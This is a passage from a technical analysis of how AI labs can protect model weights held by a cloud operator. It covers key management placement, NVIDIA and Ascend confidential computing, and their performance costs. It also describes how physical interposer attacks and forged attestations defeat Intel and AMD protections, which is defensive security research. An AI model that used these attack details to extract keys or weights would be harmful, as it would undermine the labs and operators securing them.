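A second option is a KMS on a machine that the lab controls elsewhere, either on its own premises or with another cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of policy edits. That seems too strong, because the lab's KMS also needs rules about who may have the key, and somebody at the lab must be able to change them. This option does prevent the operator, or someone with a stolen account on the operator's cloud, from changing those rules. A lab that owned its data center would also have to guard against its own KMS administrators. If the lab puts the machine in a second cloud, it may have to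 trust that provider as well.

Running its own KMS also gives the lab more chances to make mistakes. The lab has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the stored keys and verify attestation documents correctly. An error in the signature check could let an attacker pass off a malicious program as the approved loader.

The third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. The key is then hard to keep available, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and no dependable source of secret random numbers. The KMS may therefore have to run without interruption and hold the key in encrypted memory, where it is lost if the KMS stops. C8s has a similar problem with its central service's signing key, so it runs two copies of the service. A new copy must pass attestation before it receives the key from an existing one. If all copies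 fail together, the operator has to set up the service again with a new key.

### What RAND's levels require

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third option. RAND's wording supports this reading, since RAND recommends that from SL4 upward the key that encrypts the weights be "generated within the TEE and stored only within the TEE". Taken literally, this excludes a KMS at the lab's headquarters, however well guarded. But the recommendation is not part of how RAND defines the levels.

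RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, and said in 2024 that accelerators' TEEs did not. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial chip makers still exclude such attacks from the threats they defend against. A lab that moved its KMS into one of today's TEEs would therefore meet RAND's requirement for where the key is kept, but not its requirement that the TEE resist physical attacks.

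At SL5, RAND also requires the weights themselves to stay either on a completely isolated network or inside a device that can run and fine-tune the model but never output its weights. The device would be modeled on a hardware security module, and RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. The SL5 Standard instead calls for each accelerator to keep its keys in a secure component that the host computer cannot reach. The standard also bans outside network connections, which rules out a KMS that machines reach over the internet. A lab could still run a KMS in an office connected to the sealed network.

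If the key stays inside the TEE, nobody at the lab holds it either. A bribed employee then has no key to steal, but the lab can no longer protect the weights by withholding the key. The security of the weights depends on hardware in the operator's building, and the lab keeps control mainly by deciding which software may run on that hardware.

The lab also needs a way to get the weights into the TEE. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a system for testing models confidentially, gives a protocol for this. The TEE creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The lab checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The lab still has an unencrypted original, which a thief could steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a lab either destroy the original after encrypting it or train the model inside a TEE.

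### External key services

The three largest cloud providers offer a ready-made way to keep keys outside their systems, mainly for customers whose regulators demand it. With AWS's *External key stores*, the customer runs its own key manager, and AWS's KMS sends it requests through a program that the customer also controls. The data are encrypted first with AWS's key and then with the customer's, so neither party can decrypt them alone. Google Cloud offers a similar service and says the customer's key never reaches Google. With an additional feature, the customer sees a reason for every request and can approve or deny it.

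Microsoft announced an equivalent for Azure in a July 2026 post by Salim Chawro, *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. Customers have to ask Microsoft to enable it. Chawro says it is used to protect data at rest.

That purpose limits what these services can do for model weights. In AWS's version, the customer's key manager removes the outer layer of encryption from the data key and AWS's KMS removes the inner one, so KMS has the key in readable form. AWS's description of a decryption request mentions the encrypted data and the identity of the key to use, but no attestation document. The lab therefore appears unable to check for itself which machine will receive the data key.

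External key services let a lab see each request for its keys and cut off access, which would help against a thief who has stolen a lab administrator's account. But a dishonest operator could send a request that looks routine, and the lab would probably approve it. The reasons stated for Google's requests have the same weakness because Google supplies them, although Google Cloud says its "integrity commitments" cover them. A key management service that checks attestations and sends its response directly to the trusted execution environment protects much better against the operator.

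AWS advises most customers against using its external key service, saying that the risk of delays and outages outweighs the security benefit. Delays should matter less to a lab, since a machine needs only one short key to unlock terabytes of weights. But an outage would stop machines from loading the model after a restart.

### Taking the KMS offline and revoking keys

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a machine has to load the weights. An attacker with stolen credentials cannot send requests to the KMS while it is offline.

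A machine needs the KMS only when it unlocks the data, so the KMS doesn't have to stay connected. AWS describes the same pattern for ordinary encrypted disks. Once a disk is attached to a running machine, the Nitro hardware keeps the data key, and the disk can work for months without another request to the KMS. At a small sealed site, two employees could connect the KMS for an hour, load every machine and disconnect it again. This would be difficult for a large public service because hardware fails every day and demand changes, so some machine would nearly always need the key.

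The same property makes revocation slow. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a customer who disables the key to a disk that is in use. The machine can still read and write to the disk, and the change takes effect only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. A lab that revoked its key after discovering a theft could stop new machines from loading the weights, but machines that had already loaded them would keep running. The lab could tell those machines to shut down, but the operator controls the network and could block the message.

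The lab could instead write its loader to erase the weights unless it receives fresh permission every few hours. C8s already does something similar for connections between machines. Each machine has a short-lived certificate and loses access to the cluster's network if it fails a new attestation check when the certificate expires. Erasing the weights this way would work only if the TEE had a clock that the operator could not slow down, and it would not remove a copy that someone had already taken out of the TEE.

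### Theft of encrypted weights

Labs can keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, which makes them easier to steal than unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief copies the encrypted files, hoping to decrypt them later by stealing the key or through advances in mathematics or computing that break the encryption.

The exchange that delivers the data key is probably more exposed than the encryption of the weights themselves. RAND recommends keys of at least 256 bits from SL2 upward. The best known quantum attack would reduce a 256-bit key to roughly the strength of a 128-bit one, which is still far too strong to guess. For attested requests, however, AWS allows only one method of encrypting the data key. That method uses RSA, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. An operator that recorded the exchange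 and kept the encrypted weights might then recover the data key, unless the connection carrying the exchange resisted quantum attack. A lab that builds its own KMS can choose a quantum-resistant method.

A thief who has a wrapped data key could also break into the KMS years later to unwrap it. Replacing the key-encryption key isn't enough to prevent this, because the stolen data key is still wrapped with the old one, so the lab also has to destroy the old key. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any backup way of recovering a lost key, which would make that destruction final. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, since stealing that key would expose them all.

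AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message. A lab that uses it therefore has to split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs a different starting number, because reusing one with the same key can reveal information about the contents.

### Three dishonest operators

How much protection the lab gets depends on where the KMS is and what a dishonest operator tries to do.

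| Operator's method | KMS run by the operator | KMS run by the lab elsewhere | KMS inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies stored files | Works if the operator also misuses the KMS | Fails while the encryption holds | Fails while the encryption holds |
| Forges an attestation | Works, but misusing the KMS may be easier | Works | Works if the lab or the KMS sends weights or keys to the fake TEE |
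| Reads memory during use | Works if the TEE's protection fails | Works if the TEE's protection fails | Works if the TEE's protection fails, and may expose the KMS's keys too |

Keeping the encryption key outside the operator's infrastructure is most effective against an operator that copies stored files. It protects those files about as well as the lab could in its own building.

If the operator forges an attestation, even a perfectly run KMS at the lab will encrypt the data key to the operator's own public key. A single forgery is enough for the operator to decrypt every file that uses that data key.

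The difficulty of forging an attestation depends on who controls the signing keys. With Nitro, AWS's hardware signs the attestation and AWS also supplies the public key for checking the signature, according to documentation from Anjuna, a security software company. With Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips, an operator would have to steal the maker's signing key or extract one from a chip, which researchers with physical access to machines have done. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer that offers confidential computing, describes an independent service that examines the attestation. Such a service would catch altered software or a false signature, but it would accept a valid signature made with a stolen key.

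The lab can make forgery harder by releasing keys only to chips it has registered in advance. A key extracted from an unregistered chip would then be useless, although an operator could still attack a registered one. The lab can also compare the log of key releases with the machines it meant to start. This would expose a careless theft, but an operator could pass off the extra key request as a restart after a fault.

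An operator that can read the machine's memory doesn't need the key. It can wait until the approved loader has passed every check and decrypted the weights, then copy them from the running machine. The lab's key management service would record a normal release to a genuine trusted execution environment. Holding the key lets the lab control which machines decrypt its weights and when, but not what happens to the weights afterwards on the operator's chip. Their security then depends on whether the processor and accelerator can keep their contents from the people who run and handle them.

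## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for accelerators with its Hopper generation and extended it in Blackwell. This mode can keep an operator's administrators from reading the model their machines serve, and on well-tuned servers it slows the model by only a few percent. But nobody appears to have shown it working for training at frontier scale, and the chips still lack features that SL5 requires.

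### How weights reach the accelerator

NVIDIA's design needs two protected areas. One is a confidential virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD processor, and the other is isolated memory on the accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how data move between them. For a lab's weights, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts the virtual machine and assigns one or more accelerators to it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the accelerators start in confidential mode.
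2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the accelerator's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key over a connection that others can read.
3. The virtual machine checks the accelerator's attestation report. The accelerator runs no programs until this check succeeds.
4. The virtual machine gets the key to the weights from the lab's key management system, decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with the session key. It then places them in a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
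5. The accelerator copies the encrypted data from the bounce buffer, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them in its own memory.

A hostile host can copy the bounce buffer but gets only encrypted data. It can't resend an old message either, because both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption.

The lab also needs proof that the processor and the accelerator are genuine and work together. Otherwise a dishonest host could show it a valid report from an accelerator that the model never uses. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two reports on a server with an Intel processor and an H100. The virtual machine obtains the accelerator's signed report and includes it in the measurements that go into the processor's report. Intel's software then signs the result, so the lab can check a single document. A formal analysis found the protocol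 secure against an attacker who controls the host and the network, assuming that the hardware works correctly and nobody physically tampers with it.

This arrangement takes remote administrators and the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base. Duplicating the virtual machine through the control plane doesn't help an attacker, because the keys are held in hardware that the hypervisor can't reach, and they disappear when the virtual machine shuts down. A state that recruits a system administrator would also need a flaw in the protection to copy the weights through software.

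### What changed between generations

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor that shares the protection | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's own Vera |
| Most accelerators in one protected group | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Accelerator memory | Isolated but unencrypted | Isolated but probably unencrypted | Isolated, according to NVIDIA |

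Accelerators keep weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked chips next to the computing chip. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) noted that the H100 encrypts neither this memory nor its links to other accelerators, and they wrote that Blackwell encrypts both. Yin and Wang, however, state that Blackwell's memory remains unencrypted behind a hardware firewall that controls access. They are probably right, since NVIDIA's white paper presents link encryption as a Blackwell feature but doesn't announce memory encryption. Their test on a B300 also fits this account, as a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran only 0.1 percent slower in confidential mode. The firewall stops software from reading the memory, so the lack of encryption matters mainly against someone who attacks the hardware.

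Blackwell can also replace the bounce buffer with a direct encrypted connection between processor and accelerator. This uses TDISP, an industry standard for admitting devices into a confidential virtual machine. The processor, firmware and drivers must all support it, and in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that this support was not yet shipping for their system.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain of 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 Vera processors and the links between them, and says it is in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts data in transit on every bus. A tenant would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD, but anyone who compromised NVIDIA could defeat both the processor's and the accelerator's protections.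 The Blackwell claims have more support, because outside engineers have run the hardware in confidential mode and published their results.

### TPUs and Trainium

Labs that use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips have less public evidence to rely on. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data on TPUs and is designed to keep the data from Google itself. Google released a summary of an outside audit, but a month later it had not published the source code, and little was public about how it had extended the protection to TPUs. The service runs Google's own models, so it doesn't show that an outside lab could get the same protection for its weights.

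The public case for Trainium relies on Amazon's own statements about its Nitro System. For both chips, any attestation would come from the operator, whereas the evidence from an NVIDIA chip in a rented server comes from a company other than the operator.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delays come from passing commands and data between the processor and the accelerator, and from encrypted traffic between accelerators.

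Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it, a difference of about 12. They then ran a model with nine billion weights on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation. The extra time per command should therefore add about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling the commands so that the processor sends far fewer of them removes most of this delay.

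Background copying is another source of delay. Serving programs normally copy data to and from the accelerator while it calculates, but Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode these copies queue and hold up the program. Turning off vLLM's background scheduling on a B300 in this mode raised the output of a 27-billion-weight model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected server with the same setting produced 4,153, so they put the remaining slowdown from protection at about 1 percent. But an unprotected server can leave background scheduling on, which raised its output to 4,522. The protected server was 9 percent slower than that, which is the fairer figure for a lab deciding whether to use confidential mode.

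The published measurements vary widely with software and workload. Some models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

| Accelerators | Model and task | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights, generating text | 4–8% less output | Chrapek and colleagues |
| B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, default settings | 13% less output | Yin and Wang |
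| B300 | Gemma 4, 26 billion, mixture-of-experts, default settings | 28% less output | Yin and Wang |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, unmodified software | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, modified software | Under 1% less output in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, mixture-of-experts, tuned | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
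| Eight B200s | 41-billion-weight model, training | 13% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |

The 3 percent loss for MiniMax-M2.7 applies to answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens the loss was 14 percent, because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between accelerators and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Running the model on four accelerators instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5 percent and kept 94 percent of the output. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, which is plausible for a tuned service but not for unmodified software.

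The performance penalty may also grow as chips improve. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and about 26 percent on the B300, because the faster chip shortened everything except the encrypted transfers. Loading a model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds on either machine. They cut this to about 8 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance.

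Both 2026 studies come from companies in the confidential computing business, and neither tests whether the protection can withstand an attack. Their performance results are still credible because each also reports large losses under default settings. A lab with the engineers to tune its software could probably tolerate the performance loss from confidential mode for most inference. It would face the same loss at its own site if it wanted SL5, because the standard requires protected accelerators regardless of who owns the site.

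### Training at frontier scale

Published tests of inference come fairly close to frontier use. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 397 billion weights on eight B200 accelerators. Together they have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory (8 × 183 gigabytes), enough to hold a trillion weights at eight bits each. Some large services split each request between servers that process the prompt and servers that generate the answer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this arrangement, which they describe as harder to set up in confidential mode.

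The training tests are much smaller. Asad and Grunseid trained two models, with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights, each on a single server. Confidential computing lengthened each training step by 11 to 13 percent, entirely because it encrypted traffic between the accelerators. For the 41-billion-weight model, switching to 8-bit arithmetic raised the overhead to 24 percent, because it shortened the calculations but not the communication.

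A frontier training run spans many servers, which normally move data directly between an accelerator's memory and the network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes a second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for unprotected ones.

During training, servers repeatedly exchange gradients, the proposed corrections to the weights. With one 16-bit value per weight, the gradients of the 41-billion-weight model come to 82 gigabytes. By a rough calculation, sending them once takes about 2 seconds at 40 gigabytes a second and 27 seconds at 3, while the whole protected training step on the eight-B200 server took only 15.8 seconds. Blackwell servers could lose less time to this exchange, because each accelerator has its own encrypted channel of about 10 gigabytes a second and some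 communication can happen during the calculations. But nobody appears to have published a test of confidential training across many servers.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a run on 100,000 accelerators would still span about 1,400 racks. Traffic between racks would need its own protection. TDISP may eventually allow accelerators and network cards to exchange data directly inside the protected area, but both must support it.

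Confidential mode also disables the performance counters and tracing tools that engineers use to speed up their code, because the readings could reveal secrets. NVIDIA offers a development mode that restores the counters while keeping encryption on. A lab could tune its code in that mode with less valuable weights, then set its key management system to reject any machine still in development mode.

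### Accelerators that do not trust the processor

Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell falls short of SL5 because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's TEE can therefore expose the weights even if the accelerator works perfectly. The SL5 Standard requires the accelerator to control access to its own memory in a way the host cannot override.

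In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that works this way by modifying the firmware of an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A, without changing its hardware. A tenant has to trust only the accelerator, including its firmware. The processor, the operating system and the serving software can all be hostile.

The lab and the user each agree on a secret key directly with the accelerator. The lab encrypts the weights, along with the small programs that perform each operation, and computes an authentication code over those programs in their correct order. This code lets the accelerator detect any change to the programs or their order. The model then runs as follows:

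1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the accelerator's memory and lines up a list of tasks.
2. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to that memory and to the task list.
3. The accelerator checks that the tasks point to the right programs and that the programs are in the approved order. If anything differs, it stops.
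4. It decrypts the weights and the input and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, and only then lets the host read the encrypted answer.

The accelerator must cut off the host before decrypting the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them before losing access. The SL5 Standard also requires this order.

Dhar and colleagues found that the protection slowed a model with 125 million weights by 0.91 percent and one with eight billion by 0.028 percent. The largest models they tested had 13 billion weights, and they report that a 70-billion-weight model doesn't fit on one of these accelerators. A frontier model would need many accelerators, with encrypted links between them. The design also doesn't defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. It shows that an accelerator can protect itself from its host, but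 it is still far from a product that a frontier lab could rent.

### Approved operations that leak weights

Running only signed code doesn't fully protect the weights, because an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations in a harmful way. The SL5 Standard calls this a composition attack. Dhar and colleagues give the example of a host that orders the accelerator to copy part of the weights into the results for a user. Copying memory and returning results are both normal operations. If the user is working with the operator, the accelerator would encrypt the stolen weights and send them to that user.

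Blackwell is less exposed to composition attacks as long as the processor's protection holds, because the commands come from the lab's own virtual machine. An attacker who broke into that virtual machine could issue any command the accelerator accepts. Thiergart and colleagues found that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent these attacks, and they name two promising approaches.

One defense is to have the firmware check the whole sequence of tasks, as *Ascend-CC* does. A hostile host then can't insert an extra copy operation, because the sequence would no longer match the one the lab approved. This needs the chip maker's cooperation, since only the maker can sign new firmware. This check suits a finished model that performs the same operations for every request.

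The other approach is to combine many small operations into a few large programs, known as fused kernels, and verify that they cannot leak data, either alone or together. The accelerator would then run only these programs, so an attacker would have far fewer pieces to combine. A lab could do this without waiting for the chip maker, but it would have to write and verify the programs itself and repeat the work whenever the model's design changed.

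Both methods are harder to apply to research. Engineers change training code often, and people who study a model's inner workings need to read out its internal values in ways nobody planned. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method is feasible for training, fine-tuning and this kind of study. A lab might therefore reach SL5 for serving a finished model well before it does for developing a new one.

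They also leave open whether accelerators that meet the standard will be available in time. Owning the data center would not help a lab with this problem. A large cloud may have more influence over NVIDIA's designs than a single lab does, since it places larger orders.

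## Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing can prevent an operator's administrators from reading a lab's weights, but the operator's technicians can still open the server. In 2025, academic researchers built cheap devices that a technician could use to defeat the protections in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Both companies replied that they don't claim these products stop physical attacks. A lab that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting its operator therefore still has to trust whoever controls physical access to the servers.

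### Cheap devices between processor and memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts everything it stores there, so anyone who taps the connection should see only scrambled data. The four attacks in the table below get around this encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that an attacker could learn secrets by watching which memory addresses a protected program used. But such a setup reportedly cost about $170,000, so defenders could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try it.

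| Attack | Servers | What the device does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel, with older DDR4 memory | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Redirects memory traffic | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | Makes the memory miss updates | $159 in parts |

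Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they used second-hand electronics to extract an attestation key for SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. An attacker with this key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that extracted sensitive data from protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. It bypassed the software fixes that the two companies had released after an earlier attack by the same team in 2024.

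*TEE.fail*, by the WireTap team and a colleague, matters more to a lab because its attack works on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports for TDX, the Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines. On AMD, they took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

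All three attacks exploit the processors' use of deterministic encryption, in which the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. An eavesdropper can therefore recognize repeated values and use them to work out secrets. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack exploits this property mainly to read data, while Battering RAM exploits it mainly to tamper with data.

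*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September, that exploits a related gap. The processor can verify that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current. If an update never reaches memory, the old data still decrypt correctly and no error appears. On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory while that machine kept running with its attestation unchanged. They also made a virtual machine of their own pass attestation as if it ran approved software. An optional stricter mode of TDX blocks the memory read but not the false attestation.

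Two other attacks need no device. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read an AMD-protected virtual machine or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software method for extracting the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An administrator could use such methods remotely, but AMD promises that its technology stops malicious hypervisors, so it has to treat these as flaws to fix.

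### How a stolen Intel key defeated NVIDIA's check

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their workload without any protection. They did this without stealing a key from NVIDIA or breaking into an accelerator.

A lab that rents an NVIDIA server normally checks signed reports from both the accelerator and the processor. The lab relies on the approved program named in the processor's report to confirm that the accelerator is really attached.

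An attacker with the Intel key can forge a processor report for an unprotected virtual machine. That machine then presents a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as its own, as Chuang and colleagues did. The lab's key management system finds valid signatures on both reports and releases the key to the weights. The attacker can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary processor without touching the accelerator that produced the NVIDIA report.

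Combining the two reports into one document, as Chantasantitam and colleagues proposed, doesn't solve this problem because Intel's software signs the document. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system would not depend on Intel's key because it uses NVIDIA's own processor. None of these four devices targeted that processor, so they provide no evidence about its security.

### Attacks that the chip makers exclude

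Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

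The makers had excluded these attacks from their security guarantees before anyone demonstrated them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that users must trust AMD and must also trust the party that physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. They do not have to trust anything else in the cloud.

This division of work is reasonable for a company worried about malware or a curious remote administrator. But if a lab is worried about its cloud provider, the provider usually hosts the machine, so the lab has to trust the provider to use technology that is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

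TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's privileged software as well as physical access to its memory slots. A cloud provider has both. In a leased building where the lab owns the machines and runs all the software, the landlord's technician has only the physical access, and would also need to break into the host system. Physical access may make that easier, for example through the management controller, but the break-in is still another step at which the attacker could fail.

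### Proof that a machine is in a known place

An attacker can avoid the guards at the lab's data center by working elsewhere, because ordinary attestation identifies the hardware and software but not their location. They could run the lab's approved program on a genuine Intel server in a private workshop, obtain a valid attestation report, receive the key to the weights, and read that key from memory with an interposer. They would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the lab's key management system, both of which a dishonest operator has.

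Secure connections have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found an attacker can silently divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks.

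Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a remedy for both problems that builds on the identifier each processor already carries:

1. The organization that manages a server reads the processor's identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier with its own key and publishes the certificate.
3. Before sending any secrets, the lab checks the normal attestation report and then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate.

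If the attestation report comes from a machine in someone's workshop, the identifiers don't match. Stealing a key from that machine doesn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip. In tests on rented servers, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also withdraw a machine's certificate when it sells or discards the machine.

TEE Anchor explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, whether because the machines are poorly managed or because they were tampered with before delivery. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not accelerators, which the lab would have to register separately.

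| Scheme | Who confirms where the machine belongs | What the tenant must still believe |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages the machine | The organization keeps attackers away from it |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, for Intel processors only | The owner keeps attackers away from it |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, through a special key for a registered cloud provider | The provider uses the key only on machines it guards |
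| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a security module (TPM) outside the protected virtual machine | The provider guards the machine, and the module is sound |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations, by majority vote | The witnesses checked carefully, and nobody has tampered with the machine since |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance because attestation reports contain no evidence that a site prevents the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models. The scheme confirms that a machine belongs to a recognized provider, which would stop an unknown seller of computing time from posing as one. It can't protect against the provider's own leadership, because the executive in Habryka's argument could have a certificate issued for any machine.

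The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a lab would need against such an executive, because its members see a machine in person before they register it and can attach tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers these measures costly. A frontier lab could get much the same benefit by having its own staff register the servers as they arrive and releasing keys only to those machines. The lab would then no longer have to trust the operator about which machines belong to the site, though it would still have to trust the operator about what happens to them after its staff leave.

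### How hard a visit would be

If machines are registered, the attacker has to reach one of the lab's own servers. Researchers can retry an attack at their own bench as often as they like, but a technician in a guarded data hall has only a few minutes, is on camera and, at an SL5 site, is accompanied by a second authorized person.

TEE.fail would be awkward to use under those conditions. It requires bulky laboratory equipment and slows down the server's memory, which someone might notice. DDRop has neither drawback. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install its compact board in minutes and run the rest of the attack in software. They name rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible ways to get the board installed. Guards mainly help against the first, because a board planted during shipping arrives with the legitimate equipment and a government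 order can require the guards to give access.

The size of a frontier cluster also helps the attacker. A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Hardware fails there every day, so technicians have an ordinary reason to open machines and replace memory modules. An inspector who looked inside would probably spot an interposer but might not recognize a replacement module with a similar device built in.

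If the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage, an attacker may be able to copy them from there and need only the decryption key from the server. The key is 256 bits long, so even an outbound link capped at 1 megabit per second can carry it in less than a millisecond. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the encrypted copies behind the bandwidth cap too, and by having its loader erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

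The low equipment prices matter least for SL5, although they have attracted much of the attention. RAND's SL3 attacker, with a budget of up to $1 million, could already afford the $170,000 setup, and a top-tier state attacker could buy thousands of them. Cheap equipment mainly makes the attack possible for a disgruntled technician or a small criminal group. For a state, the hard part is getting a person or a doctored component into the right building, and the 2025 results did little to make that easier.

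An operator with strict vetting, inspected deliveries and two-person access could therefore make these attacks much harder to carry out than they are in a university laboratory. But the security of the weights would then depend on the operator's guards and inspectors, and the AI lab would have to know that they do their jobs. An AI lab would need the same measures on its own site, since its technicians would handle the same processors and memory modules.

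### Enclosures that erase their secrets

A server could instead sit in a sealed case with sensors that detect any attempt to open it and trigger the erasure of the keys and readable weights before anyone can connect a device. The SL5 Standard suggests this kind of response for accelerators.

Chip makers already sell related protection for other markets. On November 12, 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes as a defense against sophisticated physical attacks. The silicon itself includes protection for the back of the chip (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). But these chips are not the processors that host AI accelerators in data centers. Protecting the processor alone would probably not stop an interposer anyway,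 because the memory modules are separate parts that the seal would also have to enclose.

Repairs would be the main difficulty. If the operator's technicians can open a sealed server and reset its sensors, the lab has to trust them again. If only the lab can reset the sensors, it needs its own staff on site, or the operator has to send it the whole server whenever a memory module fails. That would take eight accelerators out of service for one cheap part. Government pilot sites might accept the downtime more easily than a lab short of computing power.

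The tenant would also have to believe that the sensors detect every way in, that they keep working when someone cuts the power, and that nobody tampered with the server before it was sealed. The tenant could test a sample of the cases by trying to break into them, which would provide stronger evidence than an operator's assurance about its staff. A lab that owned its site would have to run the same tests.

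### Encryption that changes with every write

The most direct fix would be for the processor to encrypt data differently each time it writes it, so that an eavesdropper could no longer recognize repeated values. An earlier version of Intel's SGX, made for personal computers, did this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

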